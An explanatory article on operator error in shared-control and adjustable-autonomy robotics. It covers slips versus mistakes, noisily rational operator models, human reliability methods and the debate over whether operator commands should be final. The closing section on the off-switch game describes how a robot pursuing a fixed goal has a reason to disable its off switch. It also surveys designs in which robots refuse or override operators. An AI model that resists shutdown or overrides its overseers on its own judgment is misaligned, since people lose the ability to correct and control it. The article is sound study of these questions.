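# Operator error in shared-control and adjustable-autonomy robotics

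## Commands, shared control and the kinds of operator error

Many robots take commands from an operator, the person who steers, instructs or supervises them. These commands may be joystick movements, clicks on a map, spoken instructions or answers to a question from the robot's software. Operators sometimes give wrong commands, such as when they press the wrong key, act on a camera picture that leaves something out, or ask for a movement that would injure somebody. A robot with no sensors or ability to plan carries out these commands like any others. If a robot has both, its designers must choose whether it should still obey. Research on operator error in shared-control and adjustable-autonomy robotics deals with that choice.

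The field grew out of work on machines in places that people could not easily reach. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Engineers there, preparing for space station operations, built systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and acted on it. The 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed mostly concern other uses, including assistive robots (49 papers), general object handling (46) and medicine (35). The studies tend to be small. In 41 of the papers, fewer than two people tried the system, and among studies with more than two participants, the median was ten.

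### Four ways of dividing control

In direct teleoperation, the operator's signals control the robot's steering and motors, and the robot adds no commands of its own. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann et al., 2022) describes this arrangement for road vehicles. Sensor data travel over a mobile network to a distant operator, who sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. Tesla's robotaxis allow a version of this. The company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

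Direct teleoperation produces errors of its own because the operator perceives the surroundings only through a display of sensor data, and that display is always slightly out of date. Companies that run driverless cars told the senator's office that their average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. A car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a command based on the displayed image can be wrong for the actual conditions on the road.

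In shared control, the operator and the robot shape the same action simultaneously. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on undersea robots, distinguished it from traded control, in which person and machine take turns. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018), Abbink, Carlson and colleagues found that later authors used the term in many conflicting ways. Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter definition that requires the human and the robot to interact continuously, in a joint cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. A warning light does not qualify because it supports only perception. Hagenow and colleagues treat "shared autonomy" as a synonym for shared control, since researchers have used the two terms interchangeably from the start.

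Majstorović and colleagues describe a shared-control test vehicle whose software finds an obstacle-free corridor and computes safe steering within it, while continuously estimating the risk of the operator's own steering. As the predicted risk rises, the software takes more control of the steering. Many shared controllers use blending, which combines the operator's input with the robot's proposed action, often as a weighted average. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, note that the weight may be fixed or may change with the robot's confidence about what the operator is trying to do.

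In supervisory control, the operator sets goals or settles doubtful points, and the robot does the driving. Waymo's driverless taxis work this way, and a well-documented case of a wrong command involves one of them. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped facing a school bus that was loading students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes these events but doesn't explain the worker's answer.

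Adjustable autonomy adds change over time: decisions pass between operator and robot as the situation changes. Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, built a system of this kind around two small wheeled robots, Nomad SuperScouts, and gave the operator five modes to choose from:

- full autonomy, in which the robot wanders and maps its surroundings without human input
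- goal-biased autonomy, in which the operator marks regions as interesting or risky and the robot takes the marks into account
- waypoints, in which the robot heads for a series of points that the operator has set
- "intelligent teleoperation", in which the operator steers with a joystick and the robot weighs the input against its own estimate of risk
- a dormant state

They offered a choice because an operator with two robots must neglect one of them. A robot under joystick control can be very effective, but its performance collapses when the operator looks away, whereas a fully autonomous robot is less effective but keeps performing at the same level. The joystick mode is a form of shared control, so one robot can fall under several of these headings within a few hours. Adjustable autonomy also raises the questions of who has control at a given moment and who is responsible for starting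 a handover, as Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) put it in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*. The other arrangements can leave the answers fixed. In the SuperScout system, the operator picks the mode. Other designs let software change the mode when it detects that the operator has too much to do.

### What makes a command wrong

A command can be wrong by at least three standards. It can differ from the command the operator meant to enter, fail to serve the operator's purpose, or endanger other people, including bystanders. A command can meet any of these standards and fail the others. For example, a driver who deliberately speeds through a crossing to save time enters the intended command and may get the desired result, but endangers pedestrians.

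Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by where the process from intention to action went wrong. One of his classes, the mode error, applies directly to robots with several modes. In a mode error, the person misjudges which state the machine is in and does something that would have been right in another state. Norman's example is an experimental text editor. A user who tried to type the word "edit" into a manuscript while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of recovering it.

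Norman deliberately left out errors in choosing goals and making decisions. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, covers these as well as errors in carrying out actions. An error is a slip or a lapse of memory if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was inadequate to reach the goal. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need a different one, has made a mistake. The junior doctor wrote the intended dose, so checking the handwriting would not reveal the error. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may dispute whether something was a mistake even after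 it is discovered.

The boundary between slips and mistakes is less clear than their definitions suggest. In 1982 the driver of a double-decker bus in Wales followed a route that he normally drove in a single-decker and sheared off the top deck under a low railway bridge, killing six people. Reason counts this as a slip, because habit took over from the plan. He also groups the failure to notice a hazard with slips and lapses, as a failure of recognition. For a robot that receives commands, it is more useful to distinguish errors in entering a command from errors in the intention behind it. An operator who has overlooked a hazard still enters the command they meant to enter, but their intention is based on incomplete information, so by this distinction the error is a mistake.

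Deliberate rule-breaking is a separate category. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason describes most violations as deliberate departures from safety procedures by people who mean no harm, and he does not treat them all as faults. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together, but some couplings were too short to fasten unless the buffers were squeezed at that moment. Shunters had to break the rule to do the job, and each year some of them died. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure sent the crew to an area that lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied were killed. Divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down reached a rescue boat. A robot that enforces written limits will do so even when the limits are bad.

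Operator error covers both commands that do not serve the operator's own aims and commands that break an agreed safety limit. Slips and mistakes are usually of the first kind. A violation can serve the operator's aims and still be an error because it breaks a safety limit.

### The vehicle at the ledge

Suppose an operator in a control room is driving a small tracked vehicle through a damaged building, using a camera feed. The operator presses the "forward" key. A metre ahead, the floor ends in a ledge, and the vehicle's sensors detect the drop.

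An operator who sends a vehicle toward a ledge may have meant to press "reverse" and hit the wrong key, which is a slip. If the operator didn't see the ledge, perhaps because the camera points too high or the video is delayed, the error is a mistake. The operator may also know about the ledge and choose to drive off it, for example because the vehicle can survive the fall and this is the quickest way to reach a trapped person. If the operating manual forbids driving off ledges, that choice is a violation, though possibly a justified one.

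| Why the operator pressed "forward" | Is it what the operator meant to enter? | Does it serve what the operator wants? | Is it safe for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the wrong key | No | No | Depends on who is below |
| Did not see the ledge | Yes | No | Depends on who is below |
| Knows of the ledge and has a plan | Yes | Yes, if the plan is sound | Depends on who is below |

The vehicle receives the same signal in all three cases, so software cannot tell them apart from the key press alone. It needs other evidence: earlier commands, a record of what the camera was showing, general knowledge of how often operators err (which researchers express in mathematical models of the operator), or an answer from the operator. The last column of the table does not depend on the operator's state of mind. A person standing under the ledge is in equal danger whether the command was a slip or part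 of a good plan. Reason makes a related point about accidents in general, that circumstances do more than psychology to determine how bad the result of an error is. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is funny, but a similar slip in a nuclear power plant may be catastrophic.

The vehicle's sensors can also be wrong. They may register a dark patch of floor or the top of a ramp as a ledge, in which case the operator is right to press "forward".

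### What the robot could do

Researchers have proposed or built six kinds of response, and each has its advocates.

- Execute the command, so that the vehicle drives over the ledge. Those who hold that the operator's command should be final favour this.
- Modify it, so that the vehicle slows down or turns along the edge. This suits designers who want the robot to act on what the operator wants, and those who correct the operator's input during motion by blending.
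- Block it, so that the vehicle stays where it is and still accepts every other command. People who would give the robot only a veto, a power to stop dangerous commands without choosing the goal, prefer this.
- Ask the operator whether they have seen the ledge. Researchers who want robots to question doubtful commands recommend it, as do some who think a robot should remain uncertain about what its operator wants.
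- Refuse, and tell the operator why. Proponents of intelligent disobedience, a term for the way a guide dog will disobey its owner to protect them, defend this response, and its best-known demonstration involved a small humanoid robot, a Nao, at the edge of a table.
- Hand over control, to the vehicle's own software or to another person. This is the choice of those who would give each decision to whoever is more reliable at making it.

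Working systems often combine several of these. In the joystick mode of the SuperScout robots, the software stops the operator from running into obstacles but executes the command if the operator keeps pushing for long enough. At the ledge, such a robot would stop if the operator's finger had slipped, and would go over if the operator meant it to and kept pushing. But an operator who had not seen the ledge and thought the robot was merely stuck might also keep pushing and drive it over.

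Waymo's cars can send questions to remote workers. The company told Senator Markey's office that its driving system can reject the workers' suggestions, and the six other companies the office questioned gave similar assurances about dangerous advice. In Austin, however, a Waymo car sent a question, received a wrong answer and acted on it.

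## How studies represent a fallible operator

To allow for operator error, a robot's software needs an operator model, which gives the probability that a person with a particular aim will enter a particular command. The software can also use the model in reverse to estimate the aim from the command. Researchers have built these models in very different ways, and the same key press can lead to opposite conclusions under different models.

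### Flawless operators and noisy hands

The simplest model assumes that the operator makes no errors. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines a "rational" human as one who always orders the action with the highest Q, which is the action's value to the operator, counting both immediate and later consequences. This makes inference easy, because the software can discard every set of preferences under which the command would not have been the best one. However, the software also treats every slip as evidence about preferences. At the ledge, a single accidental press of "forward" would permanently rule out the possibility that the operator wants the vehicle to stay up.

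Designers often assume, without saying so, that the operator makes no errors. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews models of people who work beside robots. One, a probabilistic model that lets a robot infer how far a joint task has progressed, assumes that the person does everything correctly. Task-analytic models, which break a job into a hierarchy of small actions, describe correct performance by definition, although some researchers have since added errors as departures from the plan.

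Another approach keeps the operator's aim sound and adds random noise to the input. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, do this for an operator who is guiding a robot's hand toward one of several objects. Their software guesses the target once from the operator's gaze and once from the hand's path. Around each guess it places a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the true target, and the width of the bell comes from how far earlier guesses missed. If σₑ and σₕ are the typical misses for eye and hand, the combined guess has the variance

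σ² = σₑ²σₕ² / (σₑ² + σₕ²).

With typical misses of 4 centimetres for the eye and 3 for the hand, the combined figure is 2.4 centimetres, better than either alone.

Gaussian noise describes a trembling hand or a coarse joystick reasonably well. In this model, though, the width of the Gaussian also depends on clutter in the scene and faults in the guessing algorithm, so it does not measure the operator alone. A Gaussian also makes small errors more likely than large ones, which is wrong for keys, because "forward" and "reverse" may sit next to each other on a keyboard and send the vehicle in opposite directions. Gaussian noise describes mistakes even less well, because noise averages out over many commands, but an operator who has picked the wrong object will reach for it accurately every time.

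### The noisily rational operator

The most widely used model ties the probability of an error to its cost. A noisily rational operator chooses better commands more often than worse ones, but never with certainty:

P(command) ∝ exp(Q/β)

Here Q is again the value of the command to the operator, and β sets how noisy the choice is. The probability of choosing a command is its exp(Q/β) divided by the sum of exp(Q/β) over all available commands. If two commands are worth 2 and 0, then at β = 1 the exponentials are e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the operator picks the better command with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88%. At β = 2 they are e¹ = 2.72 and 1, which gives 73%. The probability of picking the better command approaches 100% as β approaches zero and 50% as β grows without limit.

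Unlike plain noise, the formula can represent people taking more care when more is at stake. If the gap between the two commands widens from 2 to 5, the error rate at β = 1 falls from 12% to 0.7%. That drop is plausible for deliberate choices but much less plausible for slips, because an operator is just as likely to hit a dangerous key by accident as a harmless one, unless they have noticed the danger and slowed down. The error rate also depends on how the designers count the options. If one command is worth 2 and nine are worth 0, an operator at β = 1 picks the best one only 45% of the time.

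Setting β wrongly can do little harm in simple cases. Milli and colleagues studied a repeated game in which each round is independent of the last. If the robot acts on the single set of preferences that best fits the orders so far, it takes the same actions whatever β its designers assumed, because changing β scales the estimated values without changing their ranking. If the robot instead averages over all possible preferences, weighted by their probability, its actions can depend on β. The form of the model is a more serious problem, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that humans are not truly noisily rational.

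The formula treats each error as independent of the others. Suppose the vehicle's software holds it at the ledge while the operator keeps pressing "forward". The software starts with a 1% probability that the operator wants the vehicle to go over and a 99% probability that they want it to stay up. For an operator who wants it to go over, "forward" is worth 2 and "stop" is worth 0. These values are reversed for an operator who wants it to stay up. At β = 1, each press multiplies the odds in favour of going over by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4.

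| Presses of "forward" | Probability that the operator wants to go over, β = 1 | The same, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 7% |
| 3 | 80% | 17% |
| 5 | over 99% | 60% |

Treating each key press as separate evidence would be sound if every mistaken press were an independent slip, since three in a row would happen about once in 590 tries. But an operator who has not seen the ledge presses the key for the same reason each time, so the second and third presses add almost no evidence to the first. The software counts one mistake three times and assigns a high probability to the operator wanting to drive off the edge. A larger β only delays this by a few presses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue more generally that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, so repeated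 poor actions distort any inference that assumes noisy rationality.

### Operators with false beliefs about the machine

One way to handle systematic error is to model its cause. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that the operator chooses sensibly but has a wrong idea of how the machine moves. For example, an operator may think each key press moves the vehicle 10 centimetres when it actually moves it 30. To stop 60 centimetres ahead, short of a ledge at 1 metre, they press six times, and the vehicle travels 1.8 metres. Under the noisily rational model, the presses would look like a string of errors or a wish to go over the ledge. Under the false-belief model, all six presses were correct given how the operator thought the vehicle moved.

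The method keeps the exponential formula, with β in effect set to 1, but changes how Q is computed. The value of an action a in a situation s is

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the situation that follows, R is the immediate reward, V sums up the value of being in s′, and γ discounts the future. The expectation depends on the dynamics, meaning the rule by which actions lead to new situations. Earlier methods took the real dynamics as given and solved for R. Reddy and colleagues do the reverse. They give people tasks whose aim the researchers already know, so that R is fixed, and then search for the dynamics under which the observed actions would have been most probable.

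A single task is not enough to infer what an operator believes each action will do. If the operator always has to reach the same target, the data fit the absurd belief that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with the same dynamics, and in some experiments they also require the believed outcome of an action to be one that some real action could produce. Once the software has learned the operator's beliefs, it can assist with new tasks. For each input, it works out where the operator expects to end up and carries out the real action that comes closest to that result.

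Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, with and without assistance. Unassisted players often crashed, and they played as though they underestimated gravity. The dynamics that best fit their play had a slower game speed than the real one. With assistance based on these dynamics, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also switched actions 84 times per minute, compared with 18 without assistance. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not rise significantly. The players seem to have noticed that the software was acting on the intention behind their input.

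The study shows that the fitted dynamics are useful for helping people, but not that people hold those beliefs. A player who understands the physics but reacts too slowly might look like someone who expects a slower game. Reddy and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The method also has practical limits. It assumes that the operator's beliefs stay the same, although operators learn, and for tasks with continuous movement the belief models had at most seven adjustable parameters. It covers only beliefs about how the machine responds, so it does not represent the false belief of an operator who knows how far the vehicle will roll but has not noticed that the floor ends.

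### Why commands alone cannot settle what the operator wants

The ledge calculation can easily include that other kind of false belief. Suppose the software starts with probabilities for three possibilities: the operator wants to go over (1%), wants to stay up but has not seen the ledge (5%), or wants to stay up and has seen it (94%). An operator who has not seen the ledge thinks "forward" is the better command and presses it as readily as one who wants to go over. After three presses at β = 1, the probabilities are 16%, 80% and 4%. The result is now more sensible, since it implies that the operator has probably not seen the ledge. But the five-to-one ratio between the second possibility and the first comes from the starting probabilities the designers chose, and further presses would not change it.

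Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy π, the rule for what the person does in each situation, and wants to find the pair for which p(R) = π. Even an observer who knows π perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. A robot that has to act without further assumptions also cannot guarantee a small loss, because for any course it takes there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

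Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and found that the rule favours the wrong answers. These three explanations are all close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
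- The person wants to do precisely what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid precisely what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these accounts does little more than restate the behaviour and label it. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which the person has the opposite preferences and pursues them as badly as possible. Occam's razor therefore cannot establish even whether the operator wants the vehicle to survive or to be destroyed.

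The results about the short explanations hold for any "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann define this term but leave its threshold to intuition. They conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it would need so much detail, such as the exact strength of each bias in each setting. They also accept that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems. In practice, nobody building a rescue robot seriously considers an operator who wants the opposite of everything they do, but the theorem shows that designers rule this out by assumption and not from the data.

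Armstrong and Mindermann respond by making the exclusions explicit as normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Some researchers have assumed particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and inferred both the bias and the preferences from behaviour. A later proposal starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the errors of a systematically irrational person, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first try. Its weakness is that it assumes people are fairly close to noisily rational.

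The other reply is to use data that commands do not contain. *Lunar Lander* works as a test because the experimenters told the players where to land, so any remaining oddity in the play must come from the planner. In a simulated task, Reddy and colleagues also tried a method that estimates aims and beliefs together. It did much worse than theirs, a result they connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their method requires the further assumption that the beliefs a person shows in practice tasks carry over to real ones. Researchers can also ask the operator. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values shift with details as small as the order of the questions, but that matters less for a factual question such as "have you seen the ledge?"

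### Error rates from human reliability analysis

Safety engineers have long had a different source of data in error counts from work where a written procedure defines the right action, so nobody needs to infer what the worker wanted. Human reliability analysis combines these counts with expert judgment to estimate the probability of error. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found 72 candidate tools and acronyms and judged 17 of the tools potentially useful for major hazards.

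Swain developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at Sandia National Laboratories, and in 1983 Swain and Guttmann set it out in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst splits a task into small elements, looks up a basic error probability for each one and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then accounts for how one error makes another more likely, arranges the elements in a tree of possible events and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure. THERP gives more weight than most methods to the chance that workers notice and correct their errors. It is thorough but slow, and assessors may need one or two weeks of training.

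The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker. It has nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error rate, and 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. The assessor decides how far each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

error rate = nominal rate × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1],

with one bracket for every condition. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reprint the tables. A "routine, highly practiced, and rapid task involving a relatively low skill level" has a nominal rate of 0.02, and a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors has a multiplier of 11. If the assessor thinks the shortage applies at 0.2, the bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and the error rate is 0.02 × 3 =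 0.06, or six errors in 100 attempts.

The tables that Aghaei and colleagues reprint also include a condition for the false beliefs that Reddy and colleagues model. It applies when the operator's idea of how things work differs from the designer's, and its multiplier is 8. Applied at 0.5, it multiplies the error rate by another 4.5, to 0.27. The method can represent the increase in errors from a false belief, but not which errors the belief leads to.

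These figures look more exact than they are. If a second assessor put the time shortage at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the rate would double to 0.12, and Bell and Holroyd list this subjectivity among HEART's weaknesses. The multiplication can also produce impossible values. HPOG's briefing note *Human reliability analysis* points out that time pressure can raise the error probability for a complex task from its nominal 0.16 to above 1, which analysts then treat as certain failure. Even so, HEART has passed more tests than most competing methods. In a study that Bell and Holroyd describe, 30 practitioners each assessed 30 tasks whose true error rates the researchers knew, with ten using HEART, ten THERP and ten a third method. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true rates, and no method did better than the others, although users of the same method were less consistent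 than they could have been.

Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) belongs to a second generation of methods that give more attention to context. It assumes that people work in different modes of control, from strategic, in which they plan for the long term, to scrambled, in which their next action is close to random. Each mode has its own likelihood of error. This would suit an operator who loses control of a situation as alarms accumulate. In 2009 Bell and Holroyd thought that CREAM needed more development and noted that nobody had yet validated the second-generation methods empirically.

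HEART's nominal error rates come from industries with stable, well-described jobs. According to *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach*, Williams derived the method's values from fields such as nuclear plants, maritime work and chemical tankers. Analysts have since used it in healthcare, rail, aviation and offshore engineering. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) rechecked the multipliers against 30 years of research. They went through some 25,000 papers, of which 180 met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including the factor of 11 for time pressure. They also added a multiplier of up to 4 for distraction and one of 2.4 for time of day, which compares the worst hour (around 03:00) with the best (around 16:00). All of these conditions can affect someone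 who supervises robots on a night shift, so the multipliers probably carry over better than the nominal rates.

The nominal rates apply to whole tasks, such as checking that a power line is dead. Joystick control has no equivalent unit. If each command counted as a task, and the joystick sent ten a second with 6% of them wrong, the operator would make 36 errors a minute, which no real operator does. Answering a yes-or-no question from a driverless car, as the Waymo worker in Michigan did, is much closer to the tasks HEART lists. Even there, a 6% error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. Askarpour concludes that HEART, THERP and CREAM depend so strongly on the cases being modelled that robot designers would have to customise them heavily. Some robot software uses simpler measures, such as the expected quality of a person's decisions or the accuracy score in the user profiles of Terrence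 Fong's question-asking robots.

Recent papers have either borrowed from this tradition or left the operator's errors unmeasured. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) considers THERP and an offshore oil method, Petro-HRA, for people who control ships from land, whose work resembles that of a robot supervisor. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot whose operator takes over by remote control when the automatic routine fails. It lists the ways the takeover can go wrong, including the operator making the robot collide with itself, but it evaluates the system's design and leaves out differences between operators, which it describes as common practice in teleoperation studies.

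*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which discusses robots for nuclear gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material), questions a figure that engineers sometimes quote informally, that people succeed at a given task 95% of the time. It observes that people can be as successful at recovering from an error as at the original task. If so, a person who gets 5% of attempts wrong and corrects 95% of those errors fails only 0.25% of the time. In this example, an operator model that counts wrong commands and ignores corrections would make the failure rate twenty times too high. A robot that acts on the first wrong command may also take away the operator's chance to correct it.

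Estimating error rates more precisely would require larger studies than the field usually runs. Hagenow and colleagues found that shared-control studies had a median of ten participants. If each participant made ten attempts, a true error rate of 6% would produce about six errors. Six errors in 100 attempts are compatible with any rate from roughly 2% to 13%, and the real uncertainty is greater because attempts by the same person are not independent.

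### The worst-case operator

Designers can avoid estimating error rates by assuming that the operator may enter anything at any moment. This model includes the set of possible inputs but not the operator's aims or the probability of each input. The designer has to show that a robot that starts in a safe situation will remain in one for every possible sequence of inputs. For the vehicle, this could mean limiting its speed so that it can always stop before the ledge, even if the next input is "full forward". With a braking deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and the ledge 1 metre away, the limit is √(2 × 0.5 × 1), or 1 metre per second.

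The worst case covers slips, mistakes, violations and sabotage, and it needs no data about people. It also avoids the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the guarantee does not depend on what the operator wants, but it requires U, the list of possible inputs, to be complete. Askarpour points out that nobody can foresee everything a person might do. This is a serious difficulty for robots that share a workspace with people, who can reach into the machinery or drop things. An operator at a console can send only what the interface accepts, so the list is much easier to complete for remote control. The robot's model of the world must also be accurate, because a limit meant to keep it away from a ledge fails if the sensors have missed the ledge.

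A worst-case model does not account for how likely an error is. Askarpour, by contrast, describes how engineers might reasonably choose a cheaper safeguard if a dangerous action has a probability far below 0.001% and guarding against it is very expensive. A worst-case design has to guard against that action regardless of the cost. Some researchers take a middle course by using model checking, which exhaustively searches a system's possible states, but allowing only listed types of error, such as leaving out a step, repeating it or doing it too late.

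Assuming a worst-case operator also doesn't help a robot infer what a command was for. A robot designed around this assumption treats a skilled driver and a child the same way. At the ledge, it would stop both an operator who had not seen the drop and one who had seen it and had a sound plan for going over.

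## The view that the operator's command should be final

On this view, a robot may warn its operator or ask for confirmation, but it carries out the command if the operator insists. The vehicle at the ledge would therefore drive over it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defends a broad version, in which people can always override the automated system and the system never overrides their commands. A narrower version makes only the command to stop final. Most of the relevant mathematics and law concerns this version.

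### The case for obedience

Obedience makes most sense when the operator knows something the robot's sensors have missed. For example, a vehicle may detect a drop where the operator sees only a dark patch of floor. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that even a robot that knew its user's preferences exactly could choose a disastrous course if it lacked one fact the user had. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to retake control.

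Sometimes the robot has information that the operator lacks, such as the location of a ledge the operator has not seen. People who think the operator's command should be final can reply that the robot should warn the operator, because an operator who has the robot's information as well as their own is the better judge. That works only if the operator has time to read the warning and understands it. The Waymo worker in Michigan was asked directly about the school bus and still gave the wrong answer.

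A second reason to obey is that a robot can only second-guess its operator by relying on a model of what the operator wants, and that model may be wrong. If the vehicle's designers never considered that anyone might want to drive off a ledge, the software would treat every press of "forward" there as an error. A rescuer with a sound plan could not change this by pressing the key again, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Critics answer that obedience also relies on a model, one in which the operator never errs, and Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that infers preferences can serve an imperfect human better than one that obeys. The defenders' best reply is that an obedient robot's failures are easier to foresee. It goes wrong when its operator does, so an employer can train the operators and move the "reverse" key away from "forward". This is a good answer where errors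 are easy to undo, but not at a ledge, where one wrong key press can send the vehicle over.

Obedient machines are also easier to supervise, since the supervisor knows how they will respond. Farhadi and colleagues warn that shared-control systems frustrate people and lose their trust if they behave unpredictably or often override the user without a clear reason. However, the players of *Lunar Lander* felt that the game carried out their intentions better when software altered their inputs, and a vehicle that always stops at a drop is as consistent as one that never does. Predictability therefore favours simple rules, and obedience is only one of them. Obedience is still easier to predict than "stop at every drop", because that rule requires the operator to know what the vehicle's sensors will register as a drop.

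The last premise is that one party must be clearly responsible. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics* argues that users are responsible for what a system does and must therefore be able to take full control of it. Trade unionists dispute that users are responsible. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, written from the standpoint of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy such machines. If the driver's command were final, it would be easier to blame the driver for such a failure. Defenders of obedience can reply that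 an operator with the final say need not take all the blame, and that a manufacturer can still be liable for a misleading display. But they would then be conceding that several parties share responsibility, which weakens the premise.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed part of the case for obedience mathematically. A robot that pursues a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective if someone switches it off. Starting from this problem, they asked when a robot would instead have a reason to leave the switch working.

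Their game has one robot, one human and one proposed action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's aim is to benefit the human, so both receive the same payoff. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
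- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either permits it (U) or stops it (0)

If the human always permits good actions and stops bad ones, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the human's decision reveals which it is. This result requires the human's choice to be related to U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

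Real operators fall between these extremes. Suppose a good action is worth +1, a bad one −2 and stopping 0, and the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad.

| Expected value | Action is good with probability 0.6 | Action is good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −0.2 | 0.85 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 | 0.95 |
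| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 0.6 − 1.4e | 0.95 − 1.05e |
| Deferring is best if e is below | 43% | 9.5% |

In the first case, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so without a human to consult, the robot would do best to switch off. Deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.8e, or 0.6 − 1.4e, which is positive when e is below 0.6/1.4, about 43%. In the second case, acting at once is worth 0.85, and deferring is better only when e is below 0.10/1.05, about 9.5%. At the 6% error rate in the earlier HEART example, deferring is better in both cases. At the 27% rate for someone with a partly false idea of the system, it is better only in the first.

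The more confident a robot is about what it should do, the more reliable the human has to be for the robot to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

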